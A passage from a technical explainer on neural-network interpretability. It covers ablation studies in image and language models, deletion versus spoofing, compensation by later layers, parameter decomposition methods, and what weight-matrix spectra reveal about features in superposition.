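In larger layers, the damage from removing a direction is spread over more features, so each loses less. A feature whose direction is at angle θ to the removed one loses a share cos²θ of its squared length. For n directions spread evenly through m dimensions, these shares add up to n/m. In the pentagon the sum is 5/2, of which 1 belongs to the removed feature. With 80 features in 20 dimensions it would be 4, so the other 79 features would lose about 4 per cent each. A loss that small is easy to miss in any one feature,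 but the total across the other features can exceed the loss of the target.

### Single units in image classifiers

Experiments on trained networks also give different answers depending on what they measure. Morcos, Barrett and colleagues (2018), in *On the importance of single directions for generalization*, removed units from three image classifiers: a small fully connected network for handwritten digits, an 11-layer network for the small photographs of the CIFAR-10 dataset, and a 50-layer network for ImageNet. They wanted to know whether units that respond mainly to one class matter more than others. Their index of selectivity was

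(μ_max − μ_rest) / (μ_max + μ_rest)

where μ_max is a unit's mean activation on its favourite class and μ_rest its mean on all other classes. The index barely predicted the rise in total loss after removal. The rank correlation was 0.095 for the digits and −0.428 for CIFAR-10, where early layers accounted for most of the negative relationship. Morcos and colleagues warned that interpreting networks through their most selective units might be misleading.

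Zhou, Sun and colleagues (2018), in *Revisiting the Importance of Individual Units in CNNs via Ablation*, measured the damage to each class separately and reached a different conclusion. They used AlexNet, an early image classifier, trained to recognise 365 kinds of place. Removing a unit that responded to beds lowered overall accuracy only from 50.6 to 50.4 per cent, but accuracy fell by 23 points on youth hostels and 15 on bedrooms. A loss of 23 points on one class out of 365 changes the average by only about 0.06 points. For more than half the units in the last convolutional layer, removing that unit alone lowered accuracy on at least one class by more than 10 points.

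Taking the largest accuracy drop among 365 classes for each unit biases the result upward, so it needs a baseline. Zhou and colleagues randomly rotated the layer and removed one rotated coordinate at a time, which caused smaller worst-class drops than removing the real units. A unit's selectivity also predicted its worst-class drop fairly well. These results don't contradict those of Morcos and colleagues, because removing a unit can greatly reduce accuracy on two classes while barely changing the average.

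A more recent test adds a control class. In *Causal Interpretation of Neural Network Computations with Contribution Decomposition*, Melander, Alaoui and colleagues (2026) first estimated how much each channel (a unit that the network applies at every position of the image) of the image classifier ResNet-50 contributes to the output on each image. They then used a sparse autoencoder to sort the channels into groups that contribute together. For each class, they took the group whose use correlated best with that class, removed its most heavily weighted channels, and compared accuracy on that class with accuracy on another class chosen at random as the control.

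Removing the 2 per cent of channels selected for "black widow" greatly reduced accuracy on that class and left other classes largely unaffected. Keeping only those channels produced a network that could recognise little else. Destroying the network's ability to recognise a class took fewer removals with groups based on contributions than with groups based on activations. The researchers chose and tested the groups on the same ImageNet validation images, which may make the absolute results look too strong, but the activation-based groups had the same advantage.

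In the deeper half of ViT-B, a transformer for images, removing channels that were active for a class sometimes hurt unrelated classes more than the class itself. Melander and colleagues suggest that some of these channels carry information about a class while acting against it. A reader looking only at an activation plot would have taken these channels for detectors of the class.

### Single neurons in language models

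In *Finding Neurons in a Haystack*, Gurnee and colleagues (2023) looked for features in the Pythia language models using sparse probes, which are classifiers restricted to a few neurons. They found neurons that responded almost exclusively to French, to Go code, or to patent documents. They then set one such neuron to zero on every word and measured the model's loss on each kind of text. Loss rose on the kind of text the neuron responded to and hardly changed on the others.

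Removing one French neuron raised the loss on French text by an average of 8 per cent in a model with 70 million parameters and about 12,000 neurons, but by 0.2 per cent in a model with 6.9 billion parameters and about 524,000 neurons. Shi and colleagues conclude that, in the larger model, being able to detect a feature from a single neuron is little evidence that the neuron is causally important. The experiment doesn't show whether other neurons also carried the information about French or whether the larger model depended less on that information.

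In early layers, Gurnee and colleagues found a pattern closer to the shared rows of the damage table. Three neurons each responded to the phrase "social security" and to many unrelated phrases, but the sum of their activations separated "social security" almost perfectly from everything else observed. If later layers use that sum, removing one of the three neurons should weaken the signal for "social security" without erasing it, and should also affect the unrelated phrases. The evidence comes from activations, so it supports this prediction but does not test it.

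### Replacement values that mislead the network

An ablation can do damage simply because the replacement value is strange. In the earlier example, two orthogonal features are rotated by 45 degrees in a layer with a ReLU. The first neuron outputs (f₁ − f₂)/√2 + 0.71, and the next layer subtracts the 0.71. Setting this neuron to zero leaves −0.71 after the subtraction, which normally means feature 2 is fully on. When no features are on, the network's output for feature 2 is then 0.5. Fixing the neuron at 0.71 instead gives the correct output of zero for both features.

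Li and Janson call the loss of information "deletion" and the insertion of misleading information "spoofing". Replacing a neuron's output with any constant deletes all its information about the input, so any damage beyond that caused by the best constant must come from spoofing. They tested this on GPT-2 small with prompts such as "When Mary and John went to the store, Mary gave the apple to", which the model should complete with "John". For the median component, the best constant caused only 11 per cent of the damage from zero, 18 per cent of that from resampling and 33 per cent of that from the mean. On this task, most of the damage from setting a typical component to zero therefore came from spoofing.

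No simple replacement value is best in every network. If the output depends linearly on the neuron and damage is measured as the squared change in output, the mean is the constant that does the least damage on average. But a neuron that outputs only 0 or 1 may have a mean of 0.5, a value it never takes, and Morcos and colleagues found that the mean did more damage than zero in their CIFAR-10 networks. In transformers, zero tends to do more damage than the mean. In *Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024), zero ablation was so disruptive that the researchers had to keep more components to preserve performance.

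Pochinkov, Pasero and Shibayama, in *Investigating Neuron Ablation in Attention Heads* (2024), compared the replacement options by removing random attention neurons from four transformers. They added another option, the peak, which is the value a neuron takes most often. With half of the attention neurons removed, next-word accuracy in the language model Mistral 7B fell from 60 per cent to 51 with the peak, 50 with the mean, 48 with zero, and between 18 and 27 with resampling. The resampled values came from random characters, random tokens or machine-generated text, so the last result is better evidence about inserting unrelated activations than about resampling from ordinary inputs. In the image transformer, the peak, the mean and zero did not differ significantly.

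It is sensible to repeat an ablation with several replacements and to distrust any effect that appears with only one. In a small network, one can also list every value a neuron takes and try each as a constant replacement.

### Compensation by later layers

Later parts of a network may reduce the effect of an ablation. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, removed layers from a language model and found that later attention layers made up for part of the loss. Some later fully connected layers, which normally work against the model's prediction, also did so less strongly. These responses made the total effect of the ablation much smaller than it would otherwise have been.

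Later neurons can compensate for a removed neuron without any part of the network detecting the damage. Suppose a neuron adds 1 to the correct output, and a later neuron takes it as input and subtracts 0.4, leaving an output of 0.6. Removing the first neuron also stops the subtraction, so the output falls by only 0.6. This is the total effect of the removal. If the experimenter holds the later neuron at its normal value of −0.4 during the ablation, the output falls by 1, which is the first neuron's direct effect. The difference between the two effects measures the compensation.

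Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, argue that much of what looks like self-repair works this way. In four language models that judged statements true or false, they found one or two neurons that carried just over half of the effect on the answer. They then varied the signal in those neurons gradually instead of deleting it. With λ = 1 for the normal signal, 0 for no signal and −1 for the opposite one, they modelled the contribution of each later part r as a straight line:

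E_r(λ) = own_r + γ_r λ

A negative slope γ_r means the part counteracts the main neurons even in the intact network. A part that switched on only after damage would instead give a flat line followed by a rise. Of 81 later parts, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those slopes were negative. Lines fitted at three values of λ predicted the responses at ±1/2 with an R² of 0.65 to 0.91, depending on the model.

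The straight line fits only between −1 and 1, and Ahmad and colleagues say their check shows a smooth response but doesn't rule out other smooth curves. They also selected the parts by their links to words for truth and falsehood, so the proportion of negative slopes may not hold for networks in general. A graded ablation can still distinguish between explanations that a single deletion can't. The problem is smaller in the 2022 toy model, which has no later layer of neurons to respond.

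### Redundant neurons and the number of combinations

Two neurons that carry the same feature can hide each other's role. Let both a and b output 1 when a feature is on, and let the next layer compute

ReLU(a + b) − ReLU(a + b − 1)

which equals a + b but never exceeds 1. Removing either neuron leaves the output at 1, and removing both lowers it to 0. Single ablations would therefore suggest that neither neuron does anything. Comparing the drop in output D after joint and separate removals exposes the pair:

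interaction = D(a and b) − D(a) − D(b)

The interaction here is 1 − 0 − 0 = 1. For two neurons that only work together, as in ReLU(a + b − 1), removing either or both lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the interaction is 1 − 1 − 1 = −1. The interaction is zero when the two contributions simply add.

Dropout switches off random neurons during training, which can encourage a network to store the same information in several places. Morcos and colleagues trained digit classifiers on random labels with dropout rates of 10, 20 and 30 per cent. The networks lost little training accuracy until the share of removed units passed the dropout rate, and then accuracy fell quickly. This fits their suggestion that the networks keep only as many copies as dropout makes necessary, although they did not identify the copies.

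The remedy is to remove neurons in groups, but the number of groups grows very fast. Six neurons form only 63 groups, so one can test them all. Forty neurons form 780 pairs and about a trillion groups, and the 524,000 neurons of the larger Pythia model form about 137 billion pairs. Zhou and colleagues used a greedy search, at each step removing the unit whose loss most reduced accuracy on a chosen class. Removing five units lowered that accuracy by about 28 points on average, and removing ten lowered it by more than 40, while removing random units made almost no difference. A greedy search can still miss a redundant pair, because removing either neuron alone does no damage. Neurons with similar activations or similar outgoing weights are good candidates for joint removal.

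### Needed, but for what?

Damage from removing part of a network shows that the network needs that part for some output, but not what the part represents. Removing the bed unit harmed the output for youth hostels most and for bedrooms less, so someone with only the damage table might call it a youth-hostel detector. The images that most activated it show that it responds to beds. In a more extreme case, a neuron outputs 1 on every input and later layers use it as a bias. Setting it to zero could then harm every feature, although it carries no information about the input. Replacing its output with its mean, which is also 1, would do no damage, showing that the harm did not come from lost information.

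Activation plots and ablation therefore correct each other's errors. If a neuron responds to beds and removing it makes the network worse at recognising places with beds, there is some evidence both that the neuron detects beds and that the network uses it to recognise those places. A further test is to raise the neuron's activation on images without a bed and check whether the network's answers shift towards bedrooms and hostels.

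## Can pieces of the weights be removed instead of neurons?

A mechanism here means one part of the network's computation, such as the part that handles a single feature. Ablating neurons works badly when a mechanism uses many neurons, each of which also serves other mechanisms, because removing one neuron weakens several mechanisms without disabling any of them. Parameter decomposition instead writes the weights as a sum of components and tests, for each input, which components can be removed without changing the output.

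In the pentagon network, projecting out the direction of feature 1 also damaged the other four features, for a total squared error of 3.36. Setting the first column of W to zero in the step h = Wx, and changing nothing else, removes only feature 1, for a total squared error of 1. This has the same effect as subtracting f₁w₁ from h, without having to estimate f₁.

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025), in *Interpretability in Parameter Space*, therefore treat the columns of W as the true mechanisms of the toy model. They write W as a sum of matrices, one per feature, each with one column of W and zeros elsewhere. Each matrix has rank one, so it equals uv^T for some vectors u and v. Applied to an input x, it gives u(v · x), which lies along u and depends only on the component of x along v. Five features give five such matrices, although W has only two rows. Standard factorisations such as singular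 value decomposition return at most two components for W, so they could not recover all five.

### Choosing components by their gradients

Braun and colleagues' method, attribution-based parameter decomposition, splits a network's weights into components that should meet three requirements, each with its own loss. The components should add up to the original weights, so the first loss is the mean squared difference between those weights and the sum of the components. Only a few components should be needed for any one input. For this requirement, the method uses gradients to estimate how much each component affects the output on that input, runs the network with only the k components that have the largest estimates, and penalises any difference from the original output. Each component should also be simple, meaning that it has low rank and spans few layers, so the last loss penalises the singular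 values of the active components in a way that favours low rank.

The method was tested on two toy models, one with 5 features in 2 dimensions and the other with 40 features in 10. Each column of W was matched to the component closest to it in direction. The cosine similarity between them averaged 0.998 in the smaller model and 0.996 in the larger one, where 1 means the directions are identical. However, the components were only about 89 and 94 per cent of the true length, respectively.

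Training was also brittle for the smaller model, and Braun and colleagues got their result only by taking the gradients from the decomposed model instead of the original, a change that did not help elsewhere. They attribute this brittleness to heavy interference between five features in a plane. In a network that computes 100 functions with 50 neurons, they found a component for each function, but some components also carried part of a second function.

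A more general weakness is that the experimenter has to choose k. It should match the number of mechanisms an input uses, which is known in a toy model but not in a language model. If k is too large, the method can spread one mechanism over several components.

### Removing random amounts

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, dropped both k and the gradient estimates. They write each weight matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces:

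W ≈ Σ_c u_c v_c^T

There can be more pieces than the matrix has rows or columns. For each piece, a very small network predicts an importance g_c(x) between 0 and 1 on each input x, using only how strongly the piece reads the activations that enter its layer. Training then multiplies the piece by a random mask:

m_c = g_c + (1 − g_c) r_c

where r_c is a random number spread evenly between 0 and 1. A piece with importance 1 always stays whole. A piece with importance 0 can take any strength from nothing to full, and one with importance 0.6 keeps at least 60 per cent of its strength. The loss has four terms:

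L = L_sum + β₁ L_all + β₂ L_layer + β₃ Σ_c g_c(x)^p

L_sum penalises any difference between the original weights and the sum of the pieces. L_all penalises the change in output when every layer has random masks, and L_layer does the same with one layer masked at a time, which gives a less noisy signal. The last term penalises the importance values. Without it, the method could give every piece an importance of 1 on every input, which would reproduce the output perfectly without showing which pieces matter for which inputs.

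In the toy model, when only feature 1 is on, the pieces for the other features receive no input. Their importance can fall to 0 without harm, while the importance of the piece for feature 1 must stay near 1. A piece that mixed the columns for features 1 and 2 would need an importance near 1 whenever either feature was on, which would raise the last term.

The new method matched the true columns more closely than the old one, in length as well as direction:

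| Toy model | Earlier method: cosine, length | Stochastic method: cosine, length |
|---|---|---|
| 5 features, 2 dimensions | 0.998, 0.893 | 1.000, 0.993 |
| 40 features, 10 dimensions | 0.996, 0.935 | 1.000, 1.010 |
| 5 in 2, extra identity layer | Did not find the mechanisms | 1.000, 0.992 |
| 40 in 10, extra identity layer | Did not find the mechanisms | 1.000, 1.031 |

The cosine score measures only the best match for each true column, so a method could score 1 and still report many false components. The number of pieces is therefore a separate test. In one run on the five-feature model, Bushnaq and colleagues started with 20 pieces. Five ended up matching the five columns, and the other 15 shrank to almost nothing. The result held across random seeds and took less tuning than before.

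In the network with 100 functions and 50 neurons, the earlier method split the output weights into about 100 components, one per function, while the stochastic method found 50 pieces that act together as a single block. Bushnaq and colleagues think the single block is correct and attribute the earlier result to a poor choice of k. But this case isn't a test against ground truth, because they didn't know beforehand which result to expect.

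### Why every combination of removals has to work

The identity layer in the table tests for feature splitting, a known problem with sparse autoencoders and similar methods. A larger dictionary often divides one broad feature into several narrow ones, so the number of features depends on the size of the dictionary. An identity layer copies its input, so in two dimensions it should take exactly two rank-one pieces, however many the method has available. The stochastic method found two, which together with the five columns of W made seven pieces in all.

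In the identity layer, only the number of pieces is meaningful. The matrix equals uu^T + vv^T for any two perpendicular unit vectors u and v, so the method's choice of pair is arbitrary.

Braun and colleagues argued that splitting could not happen because extra components would stop the sum from matching the original weights. A small example shows that this is not enough. Start with two pieces that copy the first and second coordinates of the plane. Add a piece D that copies only the part of the input along the diagonal, and a piece −D that cancels it. The four pieces still add up to the identity. For an input h along the diagonal, the output depends on which pieces stay in:

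| Pieces left in | Output |
|---|---|
| All four | h |
| D only | h |
| All except −D | 2h |

If the only test is to remove all the supposedly unnecessary pieces together, D alone explains this input, which looks simpler than the correct answer of two pieces. But if −D is removed while the others remain, the output doubles. Random masks often produce such combinations, so the loss rises and the method has to drop the false piece.

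Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, describe a more extreme version. Each training example gets its own component, which reproduces the network's output on that example, and one leftover component makes them all sum to the original weights. This decomposition uses one component per input and makes no errors on the training data, but it is only a lookup table. It is ruled out by requiring every combination of components to work.

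The requirement also lets a researcher combine explanations. If one set of components accounts for the output on a French recipe and another for the output on a piece of code, a network that keeps both sets should still give the right output on both. The requirement also covers redundant neurons, which single ablations miss. If either of two copies can be removed but not both, the method can't give both an importance of 0.

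### Searching for the most damaging removals

Larger networks have too many combinations of removals to test them all. Fifteen unnecessary pieces already allow 32,768 combinations of complete removals, before counting partial ones. Training with random masks keeps the average error low but can miss rare combinations that do great damage. In 2026, Bushnaq and colleagues therefore added a search that adjusts the masks to make the output as wrong as possible, and training then reduces that error. They also penalised pieces that are important on many inputs, because two unrelated mechanisms that never operate together can otherwise end up in the same rank-one piece.

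They applied this method, adversarial parameter decomposition, to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. The method used about 10,000 of the 38,912 pieces it was given, and on average 205 were needed at each position in a text. The original model's loss in predicting the next word was 2.71. It rose to 2.72 with all the pieces in place, 2.84 with random masks, and 2.95 with only the pieces whose importance exceeded 0.1. These small differences in loss correspond to large differences in training compute. The original model had matched the version with random masks after 27 per cent of its training compute, and the version with only the important pieces after about 11 per cent.

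The decomposition still fails in the worst case, because removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant pieces changes the output drastically. Bushnaq and colleagues measured the change in the model's predictions by KL divergence, which is 0 when two sets of probabilities are identical. It was 0.83 after 20 steps of the search for damaging masks, but 25 after 160 steps and 40 after 320.

Superposition makes it hard to say how much of this is a fault. Suppose 1,000 unneeded pieces each add a little interference to an output, half of them +0.01 and half −0.01. With all of them present, the interference cancels. Random masks typically shift the output by about 0.09, but a search that removes only the negative pieces shifts it by 5. Bushnaq and colleagues accept that a good decomposition could therefore fail a test of complete robustness. They suggest requiring robustness to the removals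 a researcher might make, but have no firm rule for how much is enough.

The evidence on splitting is better. As the number of available pieces varied from half to four times that of the main run, the number in use stayed between 6,500 and 7,000. For transcoders, which use a sparse dictionary to predict a layer's output from its input, the number of units in use grew almost in proportion to the dictionary's size. A stable count doesn't prove that the pieces are correct, since there is no known correct set of pieces for the language model to compare them with.

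### Tuning, cost and the need for sparse use

The stochastic method is easier to tune than the first one, but the weight β₃ on the importance penalty still matters. In the network with 100 functions, setting it too low made several pieces important for the same input feature. Setting it too high pushed importances well below 1 and split the single output block into roughly one piece per feature. The 2026 paper traces most of this false splitting to allowing negative masks, and reports that it largely disappears when masks can't fall below zero. Results on the deeper toy models also varied with the random seed. Goodfire's *Towards Scalable Parameter Decomposition*, an account of the 2025 method for general readers, acknowledges this sensitivity and that the researchers already knew the right answer for every model they tested.

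Rank-one pieces are much smaller than the components in the first method, each of which was as large as the network itself. For a matrix with 768 rows and 3,072 columns, a component in the first method needs about 2.4 million numbers, while a rank-one piece needs 3,840. However, predicting importance now requires a large network. Based on the dimensions that Bushnaq and colleagues list, its layers contain about 400 million weights, roughly six times as many as the language model they wanted to explain.

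The pieces also have to be grouped, because one mechanism may need several rank-one pieces in several layers. In the toy models, the researchers could group them because they already knew what the mechanisms were. The 2026 method can group pieces by how often they are important at the same position in a text. This grouping can miss mechanisms whose parts act at different positions, and the method's developers rarely used it because single pieces were usually interpretable.

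All three methods assume that a network uses only a few of its mechanisms on each input. Bushnaq and colleagues accept this assumption, arguing that a network that violated it would have no separable parts to find. But some mechanisms run almost constantly. In their language model, two pieces together direct attention to recent words, and one was important at 97 per cent of positions and the other at almost 100 per cent. Removing such pieces can show that they matter, but it helps little in dividing a group of pieces that are always active.

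The result also depends on which inputs occur. Suppose features 1 and 2 always have the same value. Their two columns can then be rewritten as

w₁e₁^T + w₂e₂^T = ½(w₁ + w₂)(e₁ + e₂)^T + ½(w₁ − w₂)(e₁ − e₂)^T

where e₁ and e₂ pick out the two inputs. The last piece always reads zero, so a single piece does all the work and the importance penalty favours it over the two original columns. One could say that the two inputs have become one feature. But if they ever came apart, the explanation would miss the difference, and the toy tests don't cover this case because their features are independent.

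Shi and colleagues count parameter decomposition as one of four families of methods for recovering features, and grade each family's results by the strength of the claims they support. To support a claim near the top of their scale, researchers must intervene on the feature and measure how the network's behaviour changes. The small networks provide strong evidence that parameter decomposition can recover sparse, independent mechanisms in superposition. For language models, the most direct evidence so far is a proof of concept in which Bushnaq and colleagues edited one piece by hand and changed the model's predictions of emoticons as intended.

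## What does the spectrum of a network show?

The spectrum of a matrix is the list of its singular values or eigenvalues. It shows how many dimensions a layer uses and how evenly the features fill them, but not how many features there are. Computing it takes one standard calculation with no settings, whereas parameter decomposition needs a long search and several settings that the experimenter has to choose.

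### Singular values, eigenvalues and rank

A weight matrix W turns an input x into Wx. The outputs for all inputs of length 1 form an ellipse, or its equivalent in other dimensions, and the singular values of W are the lengths of its semi-axes. For W = [1, −1], whose output is a single number, the input (0.71, −0.71) gives the largest output, about 1.41, so the singular value is √2.

An eigenvector of a square matrix is a vector that the matrix scales without turning, and its eigenvalue is the scaling factor. In the matrices below, eigenvalues are never negative, and eigenvectors with different eigenvalues are perpendicular. The eigenvectors that share an eigenvalue make up an eigenspace.

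The rank of a matrix is the number of its nonzero singular values, which is also the number of dimensions its outputs can fill. Training rarely makes a singular value exactly zero, so researchers often use an effective rank that gives little weight to small ones. One common version, for eigenvalues λ, is

(Σ λ)² / Σ λ²

If k eigenvalues are equal and the rest are zero, the effective rank is exactly k. For eigenvalues of 1, 1 and 0.01, the rank is 3 but the effective rank is about 2.02.

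Spectral analysis of a layer with n features and m dimensions can use four matrices:

| Matrix | Size | Contents |
|---|---|---|
| W | m × n | The feature directions, as columns |
| W^T W (Gram matrix) | n × n | The overlap of every pair of features |
| W W^T | m × m | How much squared length the features have along each direction of activation space |
| Covariance of h | m × m | How the activations vary together over a dataset |

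W^T W and W W^T have the same nonzero eigenvalues, which are the squares of the singular values of W. These eigenvalues add up to the total squared length of the feature directions.

### The pentagon's eigenvalues

Take the pentagon again, this time with all five arrows exactly 1 long. The entries of W W^T are sums over the five angles. The squared cosines add up to 2.5, the squared sines add up to 2.5, and the products of sine and cosine cancel. Hence

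W W^T = 2.5 I

where I is the identity matrix. The Gram matrix has five rows and five columns, and its eigenvalues are 2.5, 2.5, 0, 0 and 0. Both its rank and its effective rank are 2, the number of dimensions. Mathematicians call a set of vectors a tight frame if W W^T is a multiple of the identity, as Ivanitskiy and colleagues explain. The features in a tight frame fill every direction of the space equally.

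The spectrum also gives the total interference. The squared entries of the Gram matrix add up to the sum of its squared eigenvalues, 12.5. The diagonal contributes 5, leaving 7.5 for the overlaps between different features. Shi and colleagues give a lower bound of n(n − m)/m on this interference for n unit vectors in m dimensions. The bound is also 7.5 here, and only tight frames reach it.

If the features are independent, with mean zero and variance σ², this total is also the squared error of reading every feature with W^T and no ReLU. The error is 7.5σ², and dividing every reading by 2.5 lowers it to 3σ², the minimum for any linear decoder. This limit doesn't apply to the toy model's own output, which passes through a ReLU.

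### Fractions of a dimension

W W^T can also be used to calculate D_i, the fraction of a dimension that each feature receives, which Elhage and colleagues call feature dimensionality. D_i is |W_i|² divided by Σ_j (Ŵ_i · W_j)², and this sum equals Ŵ_i^T W W^T Ŵ_i. Each of the five features in the pentagon has a dimensionality of 2/5, and these add up to 2, the number of dimensions.

Scherlis, Sachan and colleagues (2022), in *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks*, define the capacity of a feature as

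C_i = (W_i · W_i)² / Σ_j (W_i · W_j)²

C_i equals D_i, as Shi and colleagues point out, because multiplying the top and bottom of D_i by |W_i|² gives C_i. Its value lies between 0 and 1, and its sum over all features can't exceed the rank of W. If the features are independent and have equal variance, it is the squared correlation between a feature and its linear reading. For two features in opposite directions on one dimension it is 1/2, which is why a linear decoder could not score above 1/2 in that example. In the pentagon, a linear reading along a feature's own direction explains 40 per cent of that feature's variance.

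Scherlis and colleagues describe training as dividing a fixed amount of capacity among the features. When the division is optimal, a little more capacity would lower the loss by the same amount for every feature that shares dimensions. A feature gets no capacity if even the first increment would lower the loss by less than this, and a whole dimension if even the last increment lowers it by more. This explains why, for many features, training either drops the feature or gives it its own dimension.

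How a network divides its neurons among features can be worked out exactly when it has to compute a weighted sum of squares, Σ_i v_i x_i², with fewer squaring neurons than features. Sharing neurons between features lowers the loss only if the features' kurtosis exceeds 3. For a feature with mean zero, kurtosis is the average fourth power divided by the square of the variance, and it is high when the feature is usually zero and occasionally large. If a feature is +1 or −1 with total probability q and otherwise 0, its kurtosis is 1/q, so sharing can help only when the feature is nonzero less than a third of the time.

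In the squaring network with six features and three neurons, a feature always gets a full neuron's worth of capacity once it is 2.5 times as important as each of the others, however sparse the features are. The ReLU model has different thresholds.

### Plateaus in the 2022 toy model

Elhage and colleagues first measured the average number of dimensions per feature, using the total squared length of the directions:

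D* = m / Σ_i |W_i|²

The denominator roughly counts the represented features, because their directions have a length close to 1. Elhage and colleagues plotted this ratio against sparsity for their models with 400 features. As the features became sparser, the ratio stayed near 1 and then near 1/2 over wide ranges, rather than falling steadily. On the plateau at 1/2, the features formed pairs pointing in opposite directions.

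The scores of individual features had other plateaus, such as the one at 2/5, which the average hid. They also showed that some arrangements are combinations of simpler ones. For example, five points spread out on a sphere form two triangular pyramids joined at the base, which uses 3/5 of a dimension per feature on average. This shape consists of a triangle in one plane and a pair of opposite points along the line perpendicular to it, and features in the triangle don't interfere with those in the pair. Features in the triangle therefore scored 2/3 and those in the pair scored 1/2, so none scored 3/5.

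### The theory in *Spectral Superposition*

Ivanov, Oozeer and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Superposition*, developed a theory of these arrangements from the matrix W W^T, which they call the frame operator. They illustrate it with the same triangle and pair, naming the triangle's features rock, paper and scissors and the pair's features heads and tails:

| Features | Dimensions filled | Eigenvalue of W W^T | Dimensionality of each feature |
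|---|---|---|---|
| Rock, paper, scissors | 2 | 3/2 | 2/3 |
| Heads, tails | 1 | 2 | 1/2 |

If the features are in this order, a heatmap of the Gram matrix has one block for each game. Shuffling the features scatters the blocks, although the network is the same. Shuffling doesn't change W W^T, which is a sum over all the features, so its eigenspaces still separate the two games.

For each feature, Ivanov and colleagues calculate what share p_e of its squared length lies in each eigenspace, and call the result the feature's spectral measure. Feature dimensionality then becomes

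D_i = |W_i|² / Σ_e p_e λ_e

where the denominator is the average eigenvalue, weighted by the feature's shares. Features in different eigenspaces are perpendicular and can't interfere.

The main theorem assumes that the network uses its full capacity, meaning that the dimensionalities of all features add up to the rank of W, and that this equals m. It then proves that each feature lies entirely within one eigenspace. The proof compares D_i with an upper limit for each feature:

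D_i ≤ |W_i|² Σ_e p_e / λ_e

These limits always add up to the rank. If the dimensionalities also add up to the rank, every feature must reach its limit, which it can do only if it lies entirely in eigenspaces with the same eigenvalue. Suppose a feature of length 1 had half its squared length in an eigenspace with eigenvalue 2 and half in one with eigenvalue 3/2. Its dimensionality would be 1/1.75, or 0.571, just below its limit of 0.583, so the total would be less than the rank.

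Under the same assumption, a feature's dimensionality is its squared length divided by the eigenvalue of its eigenspace, and the features in each eigenspace form a tight frame. The second result is close to one from 2022, when Scherlis and colleagues showed that a matrix using its full capacity splits into perpendicular blocks of this kind. The newer theory adds a way to calculate how far a real weight matrix departs from the ideal.

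Ivanov and colleagues tested the assumption by training 3,200 toy models with 1,024 equally important features, 16 to 512 dimensions and sparsities from 0 to 0.99. In nearly all of them, the features' dimensionalities added up to almost exactly the number of dimensions. They then compared dimensionality with squared length within groups of features, where the theory predicts a straight line with a slope of 1/λ. The more fully each feature lay in a single eigenspace, the better the fit. The departures were small but greatest at high sparsity, where superposition is strongest and a few features spread over many eigenspaces.

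The researchers observed that training uses the full capacity, but they did not prove it, and the theorem does not explain why it happens. They have checked this only in toy models. They add that the results are unusually clean because the toy model's output depends on its weights only through the Gram matrix, which is not true of most networks.

### Different arrangements with the same dimensionality

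A plateau at 2/5 does not prove that features form a pentagon. Three arrows of length 1 at 120 degrees to each other give W W^T = 1.5 I, and two at right angles give I. All five in the same plane give 2.5 I, as a pentagon does. Every feature therefore scores 2/5, and the Gram matrix has the same eigenvalues as the pentagon's, although the angles differ. Likewise, the corners of a cube and of a square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted by 45 degrees) both score 3/8. Ivanov and colleagues note this ambiguity and identify the shape from the eigenvectors of the Gram matrix.

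Dimensionality also ignores the sign of an overlap, because it squares every dot product. The weights [1, −1] and [1, 1] both give W W^T = 2 and a dimensionality of 1/2 for each feature. With [1, −1], the ReLU recovers both features unless they occur together. With [1, 1], both readings equal f₁ + f₂, so they don't show which feature is on.

When several eigenvalues are equal, the individual eigenvectors are arbitrary. For example, every direction in the plane is an eigenvector of 2.5 I, and the pair that a computer returns depends on its algorithm. Two triangles in perpendicular planes give the eigenvalue 3/2 four times, so all six features lie in the same eigenspace, and W W^T does not show which features belong to which triangle. Such ties are common in the toy model because equal features often form many copies of one shape, such as the opposite pairs on the plateau at 1/2. When all the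 eigenvalues are equal, the theorem is uninformative, because every feature must lie in the only eigenspace.

### Why the spectrum cannot count features

The most serious limit is that very different numbers of features can have the same spectrum. Replace the pentagon with two perpendicular features, (1.58, 0) and (0, 1.58), each with a squared length of 2.5:

| | Pentagon | Two perpendicular features |
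|---|---|---|
| W W^T | 2.5 I | 2.5 I |
| Nonzero eigenvalues of W^T W | 2.5, 2.5 | 2.5, 2.5 |
| Total squared length | 5 | 5 |
| Number of features | 5 | 2 |
| Dimensionality of each | 2/5 | 1 |

The pentagon is in superposition and the other network isn't, but W W^T is identical for both. Total squared length would give a count of five features for each network, which is wrong for the second because the count is accurate only if every direction has a length near 1. The Gram matrix has three extra zero eigenvalues for the pentagon, but calculating it requires knowing that there are five features. Dimensionality also separates the two networks, but calculating it requires knowing the direction of each feature.

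Principal component analysis (PCA) of the activations fails for the same reason. PCA finds the eigenvectors of the covariance matrix, starting with the direction in which the activations vary most. If the features are independent and all have variance σ², then

Cov(h) = W Cov(x) W^T = σ² W W^T

so PCA gives the same result for the pentagon as for two perpendicular features. It can never return more components than the layer has dimensions, and its components are always perpendicular, unlike the arrows of the pentagon.

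Unequal variances make the eigenvalues differ but may not reveal the features. Suppose features 1 and 2, at 0 and 72 degrees, vary more than the other three, which all vary equally. The first component then lies halfway between them, at 36 degrees. Feature 4 lies on the same line but points the other way, at 216 degrees, so someone who took the component for a feature would identify feature 4, which varies less than features 1 and 2.

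The activations can still distinguish the two networks. When at most one feature is on at a time, the pentagon network's activations lie on five rays from the origin, and the other network's lie on two. The covariance doesn't capture this difference because it depends only on how pairs of coordinates vary together. A method that recovers the five directions has to use additional information, such as that most features are usually zero or that their values are never negative.

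In most trained networks, the experimenter doesn't know the features. The columns of a weight matrix usually belong to the neurons of the previous layer, not to features, so their Gram matrix shows how the weights from those neurons overlap. One could build W from directions that a sparse autoencoder has found, but the spectrum would then describe the autoencoder's dictionary, including its mistakes. In the experiment by Korznikov and colleagues, the dictionary missed nearly all the true directions, so its mistakes would have dominated the result.

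### Another meaning of "spectral"

The word "spectral" can also refer to Fourier analysis of how neurons act together, which involves no eigenvalues. Reing, Ver Steeg and Galstyan (2025), in *Making Sense Of Distributed Representations With Activation Spectroscopy*, record each neuron as +1 or −1 and write the network's output as a weighted sum of products of neurons:

f(x) = Σ_S c_S Π_{i in S} x_i

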